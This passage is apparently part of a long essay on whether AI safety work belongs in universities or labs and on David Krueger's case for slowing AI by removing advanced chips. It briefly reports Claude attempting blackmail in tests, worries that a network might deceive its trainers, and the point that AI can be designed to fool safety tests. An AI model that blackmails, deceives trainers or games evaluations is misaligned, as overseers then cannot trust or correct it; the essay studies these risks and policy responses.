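In 2021, a reader raised a version of this problem with Krueger, suggesting that if safety work on language models needs the largest models, a professor might achieve nothing except training students who then join companies. Krueger replied that academics could work with companies or press governments for large sums of money, and that he was more optimistic than most people about small test problems. The maze experiment partly supports him, because it exposed a general weakness in training at very little cost, but it could not show how often Claude would attempt blackmail.

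Another reason to join a lab is to influence it, and Allan Dafoe has made a good case for this. Before he joined DeepMind, he was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and informally advised two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined because he could advise them better from inside, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could reach other decision-makers. He now directs a small team at Google DeepMind that tests models for dangerous capabilities and helped produce the company's framework for managing extreme risks.

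Dafoe thinks that at critical moments in history a lot depends on who is present, their ideas and their character. He therefore also wanted to strengthen leaders such as Hassabis and Legg, who he thought understood the stakes, cared about safety and were competent and wise enough to act on it.

Outsiders have reason to discount an employee's praise for his bosses, but Dafoe advised them before he worked for them, so he had some basis for his judgement. A harder problem is that competition limits what a wise leader can do. In his academic work on whether people control technological change, Dafoe argues that military and economic competition often forces everyone to adopt a technology once one group gains an advantage from it. In the earlier example of two firms, an adviser who persuades only one firm to test its systems leaves that firm 2 worse off, whatever its rival does.

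Both of Dafoe's views can be right if companies can still make some important choices despite competition. A company might feel unable to delay a model for a year but still be free to warn a government about what the model can do. An adviser inside the company would hear about that choice in time to advise on it, while a professor probably would not.

### Short papers and long problems

Some critics think the way academics earn promotion is a bigger problem for universities than a lack of computers. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post in favour of more alignment research in universities, argued that the need to publish pushes researchers towards current systems and problems they can finish quickly. He wrote that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that we need a solution in 10.

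The post's author replied that fields progress through well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and mentioned Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as someone who made a breakthrough in an academic way. Shannon published that theory while working at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company. His example suggests that time and freedom to publish matter more than whether the employer is a university.

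The record is also mixed. Another commenter pointed out that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had done much of the work on how neural networks compute their answers. The author replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs mattered to a model's prediction. A similar argument followed the post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. A critic noted that the post counted nine relevant academic contributions over two decades and two from safety researchers in the effective altruism movement in a single year, and that those two seemed more important.

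The maze research supports part of the objection. The forum writers who inspired it had worried that a network might learn to carry out its own search for ways to reach a goal, and might deceive its trainers. Langosco and colleagues said that their work did not demonstrate or address such a learned search. They studied the part of the worry that they could test in a maze with a mouse and cheese. But a proof and a partial remedy followed that demonstration in less than five years, which is respectable progress on a problem that people had previously only argued about.

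### Freedom to publish bad news

University researchers can publish results that embarrass an AI company without asking the company first. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. He said people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A former researcher at the company said it set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected this would be harder now.

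These are a few people's accounts of one company. Anthropic has published plenty of bad news about its own models, including the blackmail results. Still, readers can judge only the results a company releases, and they cannot know which projects its researchers never started. Independent confirmation helps a lot in persuading a sceptical government or profession, even when the company's own research is honest and better equipped.

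Universities also still train many of the people other organisations want to hire, and students who want to work on AI safety are no longer hard to find. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Krueger's case for mentoring is therefore stronger than it was in 2021, because good supervisors are now scarcer than willing students. The growth in interest also suggests that AI safety has gained much of the academic respectability he wanted for it, although researchers can work on the topic without supporting restraint in AI development.

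Working outside a lab does not make anyone fully independent. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the effects of transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer and helped pay for the maze research. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier labs. Their experience helps them know where to look for problems, but it also means that evaluators often come from the same small circle as developers.

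## Coordinating to slow AI development

An independent evaluator's warning about a dangerous model does little good if nobody can stop the company from releasing it. Krueger wanted society to have that power. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, another posting of the podcast excerpts, he asked for "some ability to coordinate" so that people could decide not to pursue a development path, or not to deploy certain systems for now.

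The ability Krueger described is narrower than most proposals to slow AI. Suppose a company has trained a model that can run a business for months without supervision. Developers with this ability could hold that one model back until they understood it better and carry on with the rest of their work. A general slowdown would delay the next such model, a pause would stop every developer from training new models for perhaps six months, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from ever building this kind of model.

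Grace defined slowing down dangerous AI broadly, to include reducing funding, shifting researchers into less risky work, and halting some kinds of work until people are confident it is safe. Krueger's 2023 request was closest to the last of these.

### What an agreement needs

The parties first need a shared view of the danger. Grace points out that people everywhere eat hardly any sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to. If every government thought that superintelligence would kill its own citizens, good information might be almost enough. Because not all governments think so, an agreement also needs a limit that inspectors can check, a way to detect breaches, and penalties for them.

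A limit based on what a model can do is hard to check. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger wrote that no set of tests can show that an AI won't go rogue. Developers can design an AI to fool particular tests, and the United States and China would each favour tests that suited their own systems. If the limit were instead a list of permitted uses, people could use a permitted model to research better AI, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests.

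In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risk. According to a commenter on David Manheim's *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*, their rules would apply to as few as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in mid-2025, so 16 cost about $480,000. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power, but 16 chips fit in one rack. The commenter complained that inspectors would still have no way to catch people who spread training across many small sites.

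Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was more confident about detection. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI chips have security features that could show how people use them and allow a remote shutdown, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Krueger thinks these controls are untested and that a superpower could probably bypass them. Even an accident might end the agreement, because if a shipment of chips went missing in the United States, China would have to trust the Americans' account of what happened.

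In the earlier example of two firms, a penalty deters cheating if it exceeds what a firm would gain. No court can fine a superpower, so governments would have to rely on sanctions, the threat to resume building, or force. Krueger worries that enforcement could quickly escalate to war, so he thinks a lot about how long cheating would take. A government that already had chips and models might adapt a model to a forbidden use in days, or train a stronger one in months. If it had to rebuild the chip industry first, diplomats would probably have years to respond.

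### How takeoff speed affects the warning time

Suppose the United States and China need two years to negotiate an agreement and other countries need another year to join. If AI becomes visibly dangerous four years before it becomes uncontrollable, governments can wait for the evidence before negotiating. If the gap is six months, they have to start two and a half years before the evidence appears. A fast takeoff therefore makes it much harder for governments to reach a shared view of the danger, because they have to rely on arguments and weaker signs.

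In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger gave two reasons to expect sudden progress. Researchers, with AI's help, might find much better learning algorithms. AI agents might also become good enough at acting in the physical world to gather energy and equipment for further AI research on their own.

The forecasts leave little time to negotiate a slowdown. Krueger told the Canadian committee in February 2026 that superintelligence was about five years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", gave the end of 2028 as his median date for fully automating AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters thought AI that can replace the best human AI researchers would probably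 arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. If they are right, a three-year negotiation that starts now will finish too late.

Some safety researchers would still rather wait before stopping development, because they can learn more from advanced models and use them to do some of the research. Krueger objects that they would need to know where the danger starts, stop before they reach it, and prevent anyone from removing the means of stopping in the meantime. He doubts that they can do any of these. Those who favor waiting would still see a drawback in an early stop, because researchers would have to study weaker models for as long as it lasted.

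### Krueger's position after the podcast

In 2023, Krueger initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did hundreds of other researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies. The statement was a step towards a shared view of the danger, but it set no limits on AI development and committed its signatories to no action.

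Krueger told Mattila he had hoped for a stronger response from governments. He helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute but left in early 2024, mainly because he could not continue his public outreach there and because he thought its technical research and safety tests were inadequate and offered false assurance. He then moved to Montreal.

In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, whose name means "not inevitable". In *AI is not inevitable*, he wrote that Evitable would inform and organize the public to end the race to superintelligence, and that the barriers were political rather than technical. By then he was mainly addressing the public rather than other academics.

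He testified to the Canadian committee on 2 February 2026 and called for immediate international action to "slow or pause" AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. When a member asked whether anyone could verify such a scheme, he mentioned both lists of permitted systems and devices that track where chips are, but said it would be more robust to stop making the chips.

### Getting rid of the chips

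Krueger dates this idea to 2023. He set it out at length in April 2026, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. It depends on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind TSMC, and China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is further back. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole chain, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

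Krueger wants the United States and China to lead an international agreement to close the most advanced chip factories and remove existing AI chips. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. Inspectors would check that countries complied. Governments might also have to watch the specialists who know how to build the factories, in case they secretly started again.

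Krueger told Democracy Now! on 6 August 2026 that this was a first step, after which people could take time to decide how to develop AI. In *Stop AI*, he defined stopping as an indefinite global pause. That is less than a permanent ban but much more than he asked for on the podcast, where he wanted people to be able to refuse particular systems. He now wants them to refuse all more powerful AI immediately by removing the hardware.

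The newer proposal is less precise, since closing factories would also prevent people from building harmless systems, but inspectors could verify that a factory is closed much more easily than that a model is safe. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That argument is too hasty, because TSMC also makes processors for phones and laptops, and one reader asked whether he meant to close the company entirely. A workable treaty would have to say which production lines could stay open and how inspectors would keep them from making AI chips.

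Krueger admits that the plan also gets weaker with time, because more chips are in circulation and people can do more with the models they have already downloaded. He says he hasn't heard a better plan, though he doesn't insist that this one is the best.

Others have proposed less drastic plans. At the same hearing, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wanted AI companies to demonstrate that their products are safe before selling them, as drug companies must, and said he was not talking about a pause on AI. Aguirre wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely. Kokotajlo's Plan A would replace the race with about a decade of slower, open development, in which the economy might still double every year.

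A critic who replied to Krueger preferred mandatory safety cases, in which a developer presents evidence that a system is safe and outside experts review the argument. He thought a ban would leave AI to secret projects, while regulators could at least see what commercial developers were doing. Krueger answers that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, so an honest reviewer would have to reject every one. But if every major country had honest reviewers, rejecting safety cases for frontier systems would stop the dangerous ones without closing chip factories.

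Manheim thought Krueger was starting an unnecessary dispute. He argued that domestic law can deal with fraud and liability, treaties can deal with races between countries, and research can supply tests for both. Krueger agreed that regulation has a role but said countries would probably have to stop the race before they could adopt any rules that slowed AI much.

### Whether China would stop

The most common objection is that China would continue if the United States stopped. Krueger partly agrees. He thinks a pause by the United States alone would gain a few months, or a few years with luck, before the race resumed.

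He also told the Canadian committee that it is false to say China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, because so few companies can make the chips. China would therefore find it hard to go ahead without foreign chips, but that doesn't mean it would agree to stop. If only the United States and its allies closed their factories, SMIC would become the world's leading chipmaker, so the plan needs China's consent more than Krueger's remark suggests.

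Grace had a better reply, which is that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. One player's average results are:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
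|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should build if the rival builds and hold back if the rival holds back. Unlike the two firms in the earlier example, two players who trust each other have no reason to cheat, so being able to check on each other could be enough to keep both from building.

With these payoffs, the best choice depends on the chance of disaster. A player gains by building alone if it is below 45%, and does best to hold back, whatever the rival does, if it is above 90%. Grace said her numbers were made up, and noted that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If the loss from disaster is 100 instead of 10, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk exceeds about 8%, though leaders who think the risk is one in a thousand would still race.

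In a more detailed model, Grace assumed that AI had a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival spent everything on capabilities, and that half of any safety research also helped the rival. The best response was to spend everything on safety, because the rival would probably win and would then build a safer system. Other plausible assumptions reverse the result, so the model is a poor guide to policy, but it shows that having a rival who races is not necessarily a reason to race too.

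### Restraint that binds only the careful

Scott Alexander worried that pressure from the safety community would mostly slow the most careful companies, which is a strong objection to voluntary restraint. Aguirre told the committee that two AI company heads had recently said at Davos they would like to slow down but felt unable to while others raced.

A limit on chips would apply to careless companies too, since they need the same hardware. It would work less well against a small group that already had enough chips or found a way to train powerful models with far fewer.

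Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to slow AI down. He had in mind the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. But he said none of the labs' chief executives wanted to hear arguments for acting alone. Any of these people could also refuse, and most of them answer to investors, voters or a party.

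### Technologies that people slowed down

Dafoe argued that competition can force a new technology on everyone. Against this sort of view, Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organized a moratorium on their own work, and the guidelines that followed prohibited certain experiments.

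Her best example is the cloning and genetic modification of humans. Many countries have held back without an explicit agreement, although she thinks the technology could make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

These cases show that countries can sometimes resist competitive pressure, but they are weaker evidence that countries could stop AI. A country that edited its citizens' genes would wait decades for any advantage, while an AI model can provide one within months. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because countries wanted them badly and feared rivals who had them. Countries have limited the spread of these weapons but not prevented it. Krueger thinks AI may be easier to limit in one respect, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no government would have to give it up.

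### Freedom and the burden of proof

Mattila objected that controls on AI would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business. He accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, but thinks it is not obvious that software threatens human existence. He argued that when basic freedoms are at stake, people who want to intervene must show that the catastrophe is plausible, not just imaginable.

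Krueger agreed that some kinds of control would be dangerous. If governments let powerful AI spread and then tried to police its use, they would have to watch what everybody did on their computers. He called this "lock it down", and he called letting people use AI as they like "let it rip". He prefers to remove the chips, partly because governments could then leave ordinary computers alone. This is a good answer to the worry about mass surveillance, but governments would still watch some people because of their expertise, and a government that secretly kept its chips would gain enormous power over everyone else.

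Krueger was less convincing on the burden of proof. He told Mattila that nobody could predict the path to extinction in detail, then described an economy in which robots mine materials, build more robots and run the companies and security forces. Mattila doubted that AI could reach every remote village, but he found the scenario more convincing when Krueger explained how competition might push people to hand over their decisions.

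Elsewhere Krueger has said that uncertainty itself is the decisive argument. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he wrote that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would clearly justify getting rid of the chips. Most people would probably agree if they believed the 10%, but Mattila wants him to defend that figure. Uncertainty alone is not a sufficient argument, because people can imagine a small chance of disaster from almost any new technology.

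### Whether it is already too late

The Cognitive Revolution reported in July 2026 that David Dalrymple, whose estimate of the danger is low, no longer considers global coordination on the safe use of AI plausible. He hopes instead that well-aligned AI systems will recognize shared ideas of what is good and cooperate against harmful ones.

Dalrymple's alternative, coalitions of AIs, requires alignment to work well in at least some of the most powerful systems, and Krueger doubts that it will. Someone who shares both Dalrymple's pessimism about coordination and Krueger's doubts about alignment has no plan left. But a failed attempt at coordination would not necessarily prevent the coalitions from forming, so Dalrymple's pessimism is a weak reason not to try.

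Krueger thinks the politics could change abruptly. He expects the public to go quickly from not caring enough to do anything substantial to being so upset that removing the chips seems moderate. One reader was doubtful, replying that most people hate going to work on Monday but go anyway. Another, just back from meetings at congressional offices in Washington, was more hopeful. This reader thought many politicians shared the fear but needed to know that voters would support them.

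### Where coordination stood in December 2026

The main new agreement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

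The auditors could help detect breaches, and the standards may give them something definite to check. But standards for a company's internal controls don't limit what it may build, and a company can leave a voluntary accord without legal penalty. All six companies are American, so the accord does nothing to reassure the US and Chinese governments about each other.

Trump has gone back and forth on the danger of AI. In August, in a clip that Democracy Now! played, he said he did not want to restrict the companies and come second to China. By November he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). An agreement needs a shared view of the danger, and his remark about "bad elements" offers a little of that. But his opposition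 to robust regulation rules out the legal penalties that would enforce an agreement in the United States, and makes it hard to see how the country could lead the treaty Krueger wants.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in the statement that The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The commitments had given outsiders a standard to hold one company to, but they didn't limit its rivals, and Anthropic could withdraw them without anyone else's consent.
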